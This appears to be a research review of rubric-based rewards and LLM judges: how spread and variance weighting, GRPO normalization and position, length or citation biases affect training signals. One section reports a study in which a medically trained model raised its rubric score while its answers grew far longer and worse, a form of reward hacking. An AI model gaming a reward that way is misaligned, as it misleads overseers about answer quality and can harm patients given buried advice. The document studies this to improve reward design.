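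Chasing the Tail, which refines a rubric by comparing good answers with one another, has had mixed results. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on three benchmarks. In 9 of the 15 combinations, its rubric picked the better answer less often than a simpler one the same model wrote after seeing a sample answer. Shen and colleagues found it slightly better than a simple rubric with GPT-4o, at 67.6% compared with 66.8%.

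### How GenRubric rewards spread

*GenRubric* does without preferences between answers in its main stage of training. Chen and colleagues first teach a model to write rubrics by example and then improve it by reinforcement learning. For each question, training proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes eight rubrics, in which each criterion has a weight. Criteria that describe errors have negative weights.
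2. A second model, which does not change during training, writes one answer to suit each rubric.
3. The second model judges all eight answers against all eight rubrics, which gives 64 scores.
4. Each rubric earns a comprehensiveness reward, which is the average score of its answer across the eight rubrics, as a share of the maximum positive score for each.
5. Smaller rewards and penalties for spread and redundancy are added for the rubric and for each criterion.

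The reward for a criterion is then:

reward = comprehensiveness + 0.1 × spread of the rubric + 0.1 × spread of the criterion − 0.1 × redundancy

The spread of the rubric is the standard deviation of the scores it gives the eight answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread of the criterion is the standard deviation of its yes-or-no verdicts. Redundancy is the number of other criteria in the rubric with exactly the same pattern of verdicts, divided by the total number of criteria.

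A criterion that half of the eight answers meet earns 0.05 for its spread, one that seven meet earns 0.033, and one that all eight meet earns nothing. These amounts are small beside the comprehensiveness reward, which can approach 1. But all the criteria in a rubric share that reward, so only spread and redundancy determine which of them earn more than others.

The spread reward also favours unusual criteria because the answers depend on the rubrics. If all eight rubrics require emergency care for chest pain, all eight answers will probably advise it, and the criterion will have no spread. If only one rubric requires headings, perhaps only one answer will have them, and that criterion will earn 0.033. Comprehensiveness counters this by rewarding a rubric more when its answer also satisfies the other rubrics. But it cannot correct an omission shared by all eight rubrics, because the missing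 requirement affects none of the scores.

The redundancy penalty also has the side effect of penalizing criteria that every answer meets. Any two such criteria have the same pattern of verdicts, so the formula treats them as redundant even if one concerns the dose and the other an ambulance. In a rubric of 13 criteria, six that every answer met would each lose about 0.04 and also earn nothing for spread.

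### What happened when the spread rewards increased

Chen and colleagues tested the generated rubrics on 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research for which experts had written weighted rubrics. For each question, they scored eight models' answers with both rubrics and compared the rankings. In their ablations, they removed or changed one part of the reward at a time. These ablations are the closest direct test of whether rewarding spread harms an evaluator, because they compare the same rubric writer under different rewards, and the expert rubrics provide a standard of importance that does not depend on spread.

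The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the share of questions where every answer that the generated rubric ranked first was also a top answer under the expert rubric.

| Reward | Rank correlation with expert rubric | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.324 | 27.4% |
| Comprehensiveness alone | 0.438 | 37.3% |
| Comprehensiveness and rubric spread | 0.444 | 34.8% |
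| Comprehensiveness and both kinds of spread | 0.443 | 34.4% |
| All rewards, each coefficient 0.1 | 0.452 | 37.6% |
| Criterion spread raised to 0.3 | 0.424 | 32.7% |
| Criterion spread raised to 0.5 | 0.409 | 31.9% |
| Rubric spread raised to 0.3 | 0.417 | 33.7% |
| Rubric spread raised to 0.5 | 0.424 | 33.3% |
| Redundancy penalty raised to 0.3 | 0.428 | 31.7% |
| Redundancy penalty raised to 0.5 | 0.418 | 33.5% |

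Most of the improvement came from comprehensiveness. Adding the two spread rewards at a low level raised the rank correlation by only 0.005 and lowered the share of correct top answers by about 3 percentage points. This drop is about 20 questions out of 700 and could be chance. It is a little surprising, though, because a tie between the best answer and a worse one counts as an error on this measure, and rewarding spread should make such ties rarer. Adding the redundancy penalty brought both measures to their highest values.

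With the larger coefficients for criterion spread, 0.3 and 0.5, the rank correlation was lower than when rewarding comprehensiveness alone. One would expect this if the spread reward favours criteria that matter less to experts.

The results also fit a less specific explanation, that any secondary reward may do harm once it is large enough to compete with the main one. Chen and colleagues favour this view, and raising the redundancy penalty did lower agreement by similar amounts. However, that penalty also discourages criteria that every answer meets, so the comparison is not clean. The harm from rubric spread did not grow steadily, since a coefficient of 0.5 did slightly better than 0.3. Agreement stayed well above the starting point of 0.324 in every setting.

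Chen and colleagues also did not inspect whether the criteria had become trivial. A rubric can agree less with an expert's because it includes trivial criteria, omits important ones, or weights them badly. The ablations are therefore good evidence that too much pressure for spread makes a rubric less useful, but they are weaker evidence about the cause.

Chen and colleagues also tested the system on only the three answers per question that the expert rubric ranked highest. The full system's rank correlation was 0.209, less than half its value for all eight answers but far above the base model's 0.024 before training. Agreement would fall for any evaluator when the answers are similar. They did not repeat the ablations on these top answers, where pressure to separate answers should be most dangerous.

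### An error bound that includes the true preference

Shen and colleagues provide a mathematical reason not to choose criteria by variance alone. They suppose that one of two answers is truly better and that each criterion gives some evidence about which. If *w* is the list of weights, the probability that the weighted criteria choose the wrong answer satisfies:

probability of error ≤ exp(−½ × (*w*′μ)² / (*w*′Σ*w*))

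Here μ lists each criterion's edge, which is 0 if its verdicts are coin tosses and 1 if it always favours the better answer. Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, the part of their verdicts that the true preference doesn't explain. The bound is lower when criteria agree with the true preference, and higher when they vary for other reasons or make the same mistakes. A developer who increases variance to maximize spread therefore raises the bound, unless the edge grows too.

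Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, each of which favours the better answer 65% of the time, giving it an edge of 0.3. If their errors are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, the upper bound on the rubric's error rate is 41%. Adding 20 criteria that are coin tosses raises the bound to 64%. If the original 20 criteria instead have errors with a correlation of 0.2, the bound is 83%. The real error rates would be lower, but the example shows that both worthless and overlapping criteria weaken the guarantee.

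The difficulty is that nobody can calculate an edge without knowing which answers are better. Shen and colleagues' procedure therefore begins with spread. A model proposes criteria after seeing eight sample answers, and splits any criterion that more than two of the answers meet into narrower ones. Two filters then remove criteria:

- The misalignment filter drops a criterion if it favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from a stronger one, GPT-4o.
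- The redundancy filter drops a criterion that largely overlaps with another, as judged by a language model.

The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, it increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The misalignment filter is a rough substitute for the true preference. For example, a headings criterion would pass if GPT-4o used more headings than Llama. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also fail when people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend replacing it or turning it off in those cases. They also warn that splitting criteria too far can produce criteria based on "incidental artifacts" of the sample answers, such as quirks of style.

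The finished rubrics raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 70.0% when all criteria had equal weight, and to 73.3% with a correction for correlated criteria. Half of the sample answers used to write these rubrics came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, equal-weight accuracy fell to 57.4%, so the rubric writer may have benefited from seeing Gemini's better solutions as much as from finer distinctions. With samples from GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 54.3%, slightly lower than with no rubric.

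Training results are more encouraging. Shen and colleagues used their rubrics to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations for which doctors wrote the grading criteria and weights. Its scores rose by 5.5 percentage points for accuracy and 12.5 for completeness. Training with criteria chosen partly for how well they separated answers therefore improved the model on things that doctors considered important.

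### Adding criteria only for confirmed defects

Another approach is to look for bad answers that the rubric fails to penalize. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary generated rubric and has an attacker model write an answer that earns full marks despite a defect. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia loses no marks. Another model revises the rubric only if a quality judge finds that the defect is real and substantially lowers the quality of the answer. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

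This method also produces criteria that separate answers, but it changes the rubric only for differences that matter. With one rubric writer, the average rubric on JudgeBench grew slightly, from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

Yang and colleagues compared methods on nine sets of answer pairs, giving half credit for ties:

| Method | Average over nine sets | Safety | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated rubric | 70.1% | 89.9% | 74.7% |
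| Shen and colleagues, equal weights | 72.1% | 80.9% | 69.7% |
| Chasing the Tail | 74.0% | 88.4% | 72.4% |
| Repairs for unconfirmed defects | 71.7% | 88.2% | 69.1% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Shen and colleagues' method beat the ordinary rubric on all four JudgeBench sets but lost on four of the other five. Its largest loss was in safety, where the better answer is often the more cautious one. They expected their misalignment filter to fail in cases like this, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether that explains the loss.

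The row for unconfirmed defects is the most relevant to the worry about trivial criteria. In this version, the attacker only described possible defects, and the system revised the rubric without checking them. On difficult chat questions, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that such revisions can penalize valid answers. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because this version lacked both a concrete bad answer and the quality judge's confirmation. That confirmation may also be unreliable, because the same language model served as attacker, quality judge and reviewer in the main experiments and may confirm its own mistakes.

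Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models trained with the rubrics, improved its win rate on AlpacaEval by about 12 percentage points with either Chasing the Tail or RubricArmor. After a correction for answer length, the gain was 3.0 points with Chasing the Tail and 4.7 with RubricArmor, so both kinds of rubric seem to have rewarded length to some extent.

### Rubric writers that change with the model

A fixed rubric separates answers less and less as training goes on, so some researchers train the rubric writer alongside the model that answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* describes RACE, a system in which a single model alternates between the two roles.

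When the eight answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, RACE checks how similar their texts are. If they are very similar, it discards the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores the answers with the highest and lowest scores. The rubric writer later earns a reward for widening the gap between them:

reward = new gap / old gap, limited to the range from −1 to 1

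RACE sets the old gap to at least 0.05 in this formula. The reward is negative if the new rubric reverses the original order, which comes from the scores a separate judge model gave under the old rubric, or from a fixed tie-breaking rule if those scores are equal. RACE uses no human preferences or correct answers to decide which answer is better.

The weak point of this training is its assumption that answers with different texts must differ in quality. If two answers give the same good advice in different words, the tie was correct, but the rubric writer is rewarded for finding a reason to prefer one of them. It is unclear how often this happens. The old gap was below 0.025 in about 5% of the cases the researchers examined, but a larger gap can also be arbitrary.

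The criteria became more specific during training and did not become obviously trivial. The share containing a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%, and the share consisting only of a short label fell from 20.9% to 9.9%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, a later rubric required the area of 144 and an explanation of why the best shape is a square. Such a criterion separates answers because some are wrong. This evidence is strongest for questions with definite answers, which also make up most of the trained model's tests.

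On eight such tests, the model trained with RACE averaged 73.0%, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM, an earlier system that switches between the two roles every 50 steps. RACE's rubrics were also better at picking good answers on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for evaluators, averaging 49.2% compared with EvoLM's 46.0%. But in the safety category they scored 41.6%, slightly below EvoLM's 43.5%.

Better separation on a benchmark did not always lead to better training results. A conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single score without a rubric, reached 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above RACE's rubrics. Yet the model trained with it averaged 63.5% on the eight tests, the lowest of the methods compared.

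## Weighting criteria by how much they vary

A developer's rubric needs a weight for each criterion. Decision analysts, who help people choose among options such as suppliers or building sites, have long had to set such weights. Some use formulas that derive them from how much the scores on each criterion vary, so that nobody has to state what matters. Several methods for training language models now do something similar.

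### Entropy weighting and CRITIC

Entropy weighting first turns each option's score on a criterion into a share of that criterion's total. With *n* options and shares *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it then calculates:

entropy = −(sum of *s* × ln *s*) / ln *n*

Entropy is 1 when all the shares are equal and falls as they become more uneven. The criterion's weight is proportional to 1 − entropy, so a criterion gets no weight if every option scores the same on it.

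CRITIC, which Diakoulaki and colleagues published in 1995, also gives less weight to criteria that duplicate one another. It rescales each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the version that Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, use for language models, the weight is proportional to:

standard deviation × sum of (1 − correlation with each other criterion)

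The name stands for "criteria importance through intercriteria correlation", but nothing in the formula measures importance.

Suppose a hospital compares four suppliers of a drug. Their purity is 99%, 99%, 99% and 98%, and their delivery ratings are 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. Entropy weighting gives purity about 0.01% of the total weight because the four purity values are almost equal. CRITIC gives it 54% because it rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1, which stretches a gap of one percentage point to the full range. Neither formula accounts for whether the extra impurity is harmful, so the CRITIC weight is far too high if the impurity is harmless, and the entropy weight is far too low if it is toxic.

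### How spread relates to human weights

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, checked whether the criteria people consider important are also the ones on which a model's answers differ. They had two models answer 1,300 prompts several times each, before any training on rubrics. Some prompts were questions about images, and the rest came from HealthBench, where doctors had written and weighted the criteria. The weight people gave a criterion was essentially uncorrelated with how much the answers varied in meeting it. For roughly half of all criteria, and roughly half of those with the highest weights, either every answer met the criterion or none did.

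Replacing human weights with variances would therefore discard the information in the human weights, but it would not consistently give the most important criteria the least weight. This is some evidence against a general rule that important criteria vary least, which Popham feared was true of school tests. The relation between importance and variance could still change during training, as a model learns to meet the criteria that bring it the most reward.

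### What five methods do with an essential criterion

In a weighted sum, the weight of an essential criterion affects GRPO only when some rollouts meet the criterion and others fail it.

**DIVA**, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, weights each criterion by its variance across the rollouts. For yes-or-no verdicts, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, write it as:

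reward = sum of (variance + *c*) × verdict / sum of (variance + *c*)

Here *c* is a tiny constant, and the human weights are no longer used. If all rollouts meet an essential criterion, its weight is only *c*. If one rollout in eight fails it, its variance is still less than half that of a criterion that splits the group evenly. Cook and colleagues argue that their method stops trivial or redundant items from diluting the reward. It does remove items that every answer meets, but these can include emergency advice.

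**POW3R**, by Tyagi and colleagues, keeps the human weights and multiplies each by a factor that starts at 1. After each pass through the training prompts, it updates the factors in four steps:

1. It calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on each criterion.
2. It divides this by the weighted average for the criterion's category, such as truthfulness or style.
3. It averages the result with 1 and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5.
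4. It moves the old factor a fifth of the way towards this value.

The factor for an essential criterion that all rollouts meet therefore never falls below 0.67. Within a category, a criterion with a human weight of 5 always counts for more than one with a weight of 2, but it can count for less than one with a weight of 3.

Human weights have less influence on the balance between categories, because POW3R gives every category in a rubric the same total weight. Suppose a rubric has five truthfulness criteria with a weight of 5 each and one style criterion with a weight of 2. The style criterion makes up 7% of an ordinary weighted sum but half of POW3R's reward.

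**Rubric Response Theory (RRT)**, by Yazdani and colleagues, replaces the weighted sum with an estimate of each rollout's overall quality. It uses a version of the two-parameter model from educational testing, in which every criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination. A neural network predicts these two values from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the method updates the network as new verdicts come in. The reward, which does not depend on the rubric's points, is the quality level that best explains a rollout's passes and fails, assuming quality is normally distributed.

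RRT treats failure on an easy criterion as strong evidence of low quality. If rollouts of a given quality meet one criterion 95% of the time and another 50%, and both criteria have the same discrimination, RRT gives the easier one 36% more weight at that quality level. With the same pass rates, DIVA would give the easier one 81% less weight. RRT thus protects an essential criterion that nearly every rollout meets, but only because the criterion is easy, so it would also protect a trivial one such as "ends with a full stop".

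It can also favour obscure achievements. Yazdani and colleagues prove that an answer meeting one very hard criterion can outrank an answer meeting two other criteria. With their settings, if all three criteria have equal discrimination and the other two are of average difficulty, this happens only when the hard criterion is close to the greatest difficulty the network can assign.

RRT can save money by judging only the criteria predicted to be most informative. Very easy criteria provide little information on average, so RRT may skip one that is essential and miss a failure.

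**RAR²**, from *RAR²* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and three universities, tries to remove judge noise. If *q* is the probability that the judge passes a particular rollout on a criterion, then:

variance of the verdicts = variance of *q* + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term reflects stable differences between rollouts and the second reflects noise. A single verdict per rollout cannot separate them, so the judge repeats each verdict several times. RAR² keeps a criterion at its human weight if stable differences probably account for at least half the variance in the average verdicts.

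An essential criterion that all rollouts meet may fail this test because it shows no stable differences. But RAR² exempts criteria when it has too little evidence or when the developer protects them. It also tests each group of rollouts separately, so the criterion can pass in a group where one rollout clearly fails it. The greater danger is that RAR² may drop important criteria as noisy because they are hard to judge. A judge's consistent preference for headings, however, would easily pass. More consistent verdicts can also be less accurate. In *RAR²*, when the judge always chose its most probable next word, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

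**MatrixReward** has a judge compare every pair of rollouts on each criterion. A rollout's score on the criterion is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The method calculates CRITIC weights from these scores and mixes them with importance weights that a language model assigned when it wrote the rubric. Shen, Liu and colleagues include the importance weights because, they acknowledge, CRITIC weights do not reflect how important a criterion is. If all rollouts tie on an essential criterion, its CRITIC weight is zero, but the criterion usually keeps part of its importance weight.

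The mixing formula tends to favour whichever set of weights is more uneven. If the stored importance weights are all equal, as in a rubric where every criterion is equally essential, they drop out and only the CRITIC weights remain.

To compare the methods, suppose a rubric gives the right dose a weight of 5 and headings a weight of 1, in the same category. One rollout in eight gets the dose wrong, and four lack headings. The table shows how many times as much the dose counts:

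| Method | Weight of the dose relative to headings |
|---|---|
| Fixed human weights | 5.0 |
| RAR², if it keeps both criteria | 5.0 |
| MatrixReward, before it converts weighted scores into a reward | 2.4 |
| POW3R, with both factors at their limits | 2.2 |
| RRT, with equal discrimination and difficulties that match the pass rates | 1.2 |
| DIVA | 0.4 |

Some researchers give more weight to criteria that the model fails, rather than to criteria whose scores vary. In *CompoWorld* (2026), a criterion's weight is a constant plus the share of rollouts that fail it, so a criterion that every rollout meets is weighted by the constant alone. *MetaRubric* (2026) also shifts weight towards requirements that the model misses, but starts from four levels of severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication". *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) instead fits the weights so that rubric scores agree with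 the final results of coding tasks.

### What the experiments found

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on HealthBench and three on their image questions, with three runs for each reward. On 500 difficult HealthBench conversations, POW3R scored 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher than an ordinary weighted sum. Part of this gain came from giving all categories equal weight. POW3R scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than a version that made only that change.

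Other researchers have since compared POW3R, or a method modelled on it, with ordinary weights:

| Study and model | Ordinary weights | POW3R or similar |
|---|---|---|
| *RAR²*, Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 32.1 |
| *RAR²*, Qwen3-30B | 43.9 | 45.6 |
| Yazdani and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| *RuACT*, Qwen3-1.7B | 45.0 | 45.3 |
| *RuACT*, Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Shen, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 54.8 | 53.0 |

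POW3R did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by a small margin. The exception used rubrics with only three to five criteria. That may leave too little to reweight, but Shen, Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Removing noise seems to help more than emphasizing contrast. Over five test sets in medicine, finance, law and other professions, RAR² averaged 33.7 with one model and 47.5 with another, using three runs of each. These scores were 1.6 and 1.9 points above POW3R's. Criteria with unstable verdicts had made up more than 40% of the learning signal on HealthBench. RAR² also beat the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains on one class of criteria at a time. That method separates the classes partly because a weighted average of all criteria varies less between rollouts than the separate classes do. But averaging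 also cancels noise, so a smaller spread is not necessarily a defect.

MatrixReward averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended requests. It averaged 60.2 with the stored weights alone, 61.5 when entropy weights replaced the CRITIC weights in the mixture, and 62.2 when weights based on principal components replaced them. Data-driven weights therefore helped, but the pairwise comparisons mattered more, since the average fell to 57.9 when the judge scored rollouts one at a time. The same language model acted as judge in training and in the final tests, so some of the gain may come from learning that model's preferences.

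The results for DIVA are mixed. Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval with Qwen3-8B. In the experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, a model trained with DIVA earned 73.1% of the available rubric points, compared with 73.8% for ordinary GRPO, 74.7% for POW3R and 75.5% for RRT. RRT also discards human weights and did best, so discarding them may not be what lowered DIVA's score.

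### Whether the tests could reveal a drift towards trivia

Yazdani and colleagues' main result is that training Qwen3.5-4B with RRT instead of GRPO raised its criterion score, the share of criteria its answers meet, by 1.7 percentage points. This is an average over four sets of medical, scientific and general questions. They trained only one model for each condition, so their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points.

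A criterion score counts every criterion equally, so it cannot show a drift towards trivia. Suppose a model's answer meets 27 of 30 criteria. If further training makes the model get the dose wrong but add headings and a friendlier tone, its answer meets 28, and the score rises by more than 3 points.

The score weighted by rubric points is a better test, because a gain that came mainly from minor criteria should be smaller when weighted. RRT also gained 1.7 points on this score. In medicine, a version of RRT whose network stayed fixed during training gained 2.4 points by the plain count and 3.0 by the weighted one. RRT's answers were 11% to 48% shorter than GRPO's, depending on the model, so it did not succeed by padding them. However, a generator rather than a panel of doctors set the medical and scientific weights, and the fourth data set gave every criterion one point.

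The evidence for POW3R is stronger on this question, because HealthBench uses doctors' weights. Tyagi and colleagues also measured how often answers met every required criterion, so that minor successes could not make up for an essential failure. On the image questions, POW3R raised this share by 0.9 to 1.5 points compared with equal category weights. On HealthBench, where few answers met every criterion, it made little difference.

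### How normalization enlarges small gaps

As the chest-pain example showed, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo careful weighting. Rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, although the gap is a hundredth as large.

A low weight therefore limits the influence of a trivial criterion only while something more important also varies.

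The division also enlarges the effect of stray verdicts. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same answers three times, an average of 1.27% of verdicts disagreed with the consensus. With eight rollouts and 30 criteria, that is about three of 240 verdicts. If the rollouts are otherwise equal, those three verdicts determine all the advantages.

Tyagi and colleagues found that POW3R widened the spread of rewards by 25% to 37%. Because GRPO then divides by that spread, the extra width has no effect of its own. Any benefit has to come from changing the relative influence of the criteria or from breaking exact ties.

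The simplest remedy, which Dr. GRPO introduced in 2025, is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The algorithm in *RAR²* does this too. The advantages are then ±0.005 in the first case and ±0.5 in the second. In the comparison by Shen, Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 63.9 to 66.7, but its average over four benchmarks was 52.9, below GRPO's 54.8. DAPO, also from 2025, averaged 56.1, but it discards only groups with exact ties, so it would still train on rewards of 0.80 and 0.81.

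GDPO, a method from 2026 that averaged 55.6, standardizes each part of the reward separately before adding the parts together. This gives a yes-or-no criterion more weight the less it varies, which is the reverse of weighting by variance. If one rollout in eight gets the dose wrong and half lack headings, the dose gets about 1.5 times as much weight as headings before any human weights apply. But if all eight rollouts meet a criterion and the evaluator mistakenly fails one, that error gets the same extra weight.

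*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has the judge compare rollouts directly on one criterion at a time, because in an overall verdict on *K* equally weighted criteria, the signal from each one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*K*². But a win rate gives a narrow win the same weight as a clear one, so it can enlarge small gaps even before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

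*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) describes a case in which training on medical rubrics raised the score but made the answers worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary weighted sum and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage was the score on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness was the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

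The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. It answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. A language model, not a doctor, applied the criteria, but two LLM judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue.

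The researchers blame adding points together, which lets an answer make up for failing important criteria by meeting easy ones. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

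The study used fixed weights, not weights based on variance, and it lists weights among the factors that did not account for the decline in appropriateness. Making the answers 42% shorter did not restore appropriateness either. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss.

The researchers' full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the requirement's points. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up points may not be the only cause of the drop.

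DIVA, POW3R and RAR² all keep the weighted sum, so enough minor successes can still outweigh an essential failure. *RVPO* addresses this by penalizing variance between the rewards an answer receives for different objectives, which favours answers that do reasonably well on all of them.

The fall in appropriateness also weakens the evidence from HealthBench. *RAR²* and Tyagi et al. report gains on the same kind of score that rose here while appropriateness fell by half. Their gains make a drift towards low-weight criteria unlikely, but they don't rule out answers that bury the key advice. Appropriateness may not have fallen in their models, which were trained on doctors' criteria instead of generated ones. Testing this would require scoring those models on criteria not used in their training.

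## Judges made to choose between equally good answers

Many LLM judges compare two answers and name a winner. If the answers are equally good and the judge can't call a tie, it has to call one better, which is a false preference. Equal pairs can be common. In the translation competition, experts gave two translations the same score about half the time.

A simple model shows what can decide such a verdict:

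lead of the first answer = difference in quality + effect of position + effect of style + random error

The judge picks the first answer if its lead is positive and the second if it is negative. Suppose coming first adds 0.1 to the lead. If only the second answer gives the right dose, it might be better by 5, and the 0.1 makes no difference. If both answers are equally good and have the same style, the 0.1 decides the verdict. Requiring a winner therefore has much the same effect as dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO, because a trivial factor has as much effect as an important one when nothing else separates the answers.

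A judge that can call a tie will do so when one answer's lead over the other is below some threshold. A higher threshold prevents more false preferences but also makes the judge miss more real differences.

### Position and length

Researchers test for position effects by asking for the same comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A judge that picks the same answer both times may be responding to its content, but one that picks the same slot both times, such as whichever answer comes first, has contradicted itself. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would contradict itself this way in half of all pairs.

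In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held all summaries to a tight word limit, the longer one won 57%.

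Position still had a large effect on judges' choices between these length-controlled summaries. When the judges had to name a winner, they picked the same slot in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, so the first if the article came before both summaries and the second if it came after. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot both times in 52% of pairs and the second slot both times in 1%.

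Zarei and colleagues suggest that position determines the verdict when a judge cannot see a difference in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this, citing evidence that position matters most when the gap in quality is small. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), verdicts on pairs of research papers were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak. The summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study provide little support, because pairs with contradictory verdicts were barely more alike in meaning than other pairs (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 is the maximum). Nobody asked human readers which summaries were equally good.

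The effect also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and it favoured the second slot in 794 of them and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference for the second slot.

Asking a judge to repeat a verdict without swapping the answers doesn't reveal whether their position affected it. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges, at 0.992, but was also among those most influenced by position.

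### False preferences when ties are allowed

A tie option does not always prevent false preferences. Usami and colleagues let their judges call ties, and on ordinary text the judges almost never preferred one of two exact copies, which the study calls "dark current". An older model, Llama-3.1-8B, named a winner in all 80 comparisons of identical blank texts, but that is a fault in handling odd inputs.

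Differently worded answers caused far more trouble. The researchers wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and made 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Three older open models judged each pair in both orders, for 120 verdicts per model:

| Judge | False preferences | Same answer both times | Same slot both times | Tie in one order only | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
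| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The last four columns count pairs. They account for the false preferences as follows:

share of false preferences = share with the same answer twice + share with the same slot twice + ½ × share with a tie in one order only

For Qwen2.5-32B this is (0 + 5 + 10.5) / 60, or 0.258. The first term measures stable preferences for content, and the second measures the effect of position.

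Llama's false preferences came almost entirely from the answers' position. Qwen2.5-14B appears to combine position with stable preferences for content. It picked the same answer twice in 27 of 60 pairs, but choosing at random would give about 30 such pairs, so this is weak evidence that it preferred anything about those answers. A stable preference could also be justified, since two answers that meet the same five requirements may still differ in clarity.

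Usami and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in a later experiment with computer code. They wrote 96 pairs of different programs and checked every permitted input to confirm that both programs in a pair always gave the same result. Three newer models, Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, called every pair a tie, whichever program came first. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b also preferred a correct program to a faulty one at least 95% of the time, so they weren't calling everything a tie.

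This is good evidence that current judges can recognize equality when the standard is clear. However, the programs were simple, and the prompts told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency. When the researchers also showed the judges a third, faulty program that could not win, Qwen3.8's share of ties on 32 equivalent pairs fell from 100% to 86% under the more neutral of two prompts. The verdicts of gpt-oss-120b did not change.

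Recent judges do less well when the difference looks like a sign of quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took 200 answers and added citations to a copy of each without adding any facts. The judges could call a tie, but GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. The plain version almost never won. When the two texts were identical, Claude and DeepSeek always called a tie.

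Adding filler instead of citations made an answer lose at least 92% of the time, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. GPT-5.5 preferred answers with only the titles of sources added in 59% of cases. A reader who wants to check an answer might reasonably prefer the version with sources, but these preferences are mistakes if the judge's task is to compare only the substance of the answers.

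Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared researchers with LLM judges, which had to name a winner, on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. A standard increase in the diversity of an answer's citations raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points with the researchers and 5 to 8 points with the LLM judges. The answers were not matched for quality, so the result shows that the two groups differ in taste, but not how either group breaks ties.

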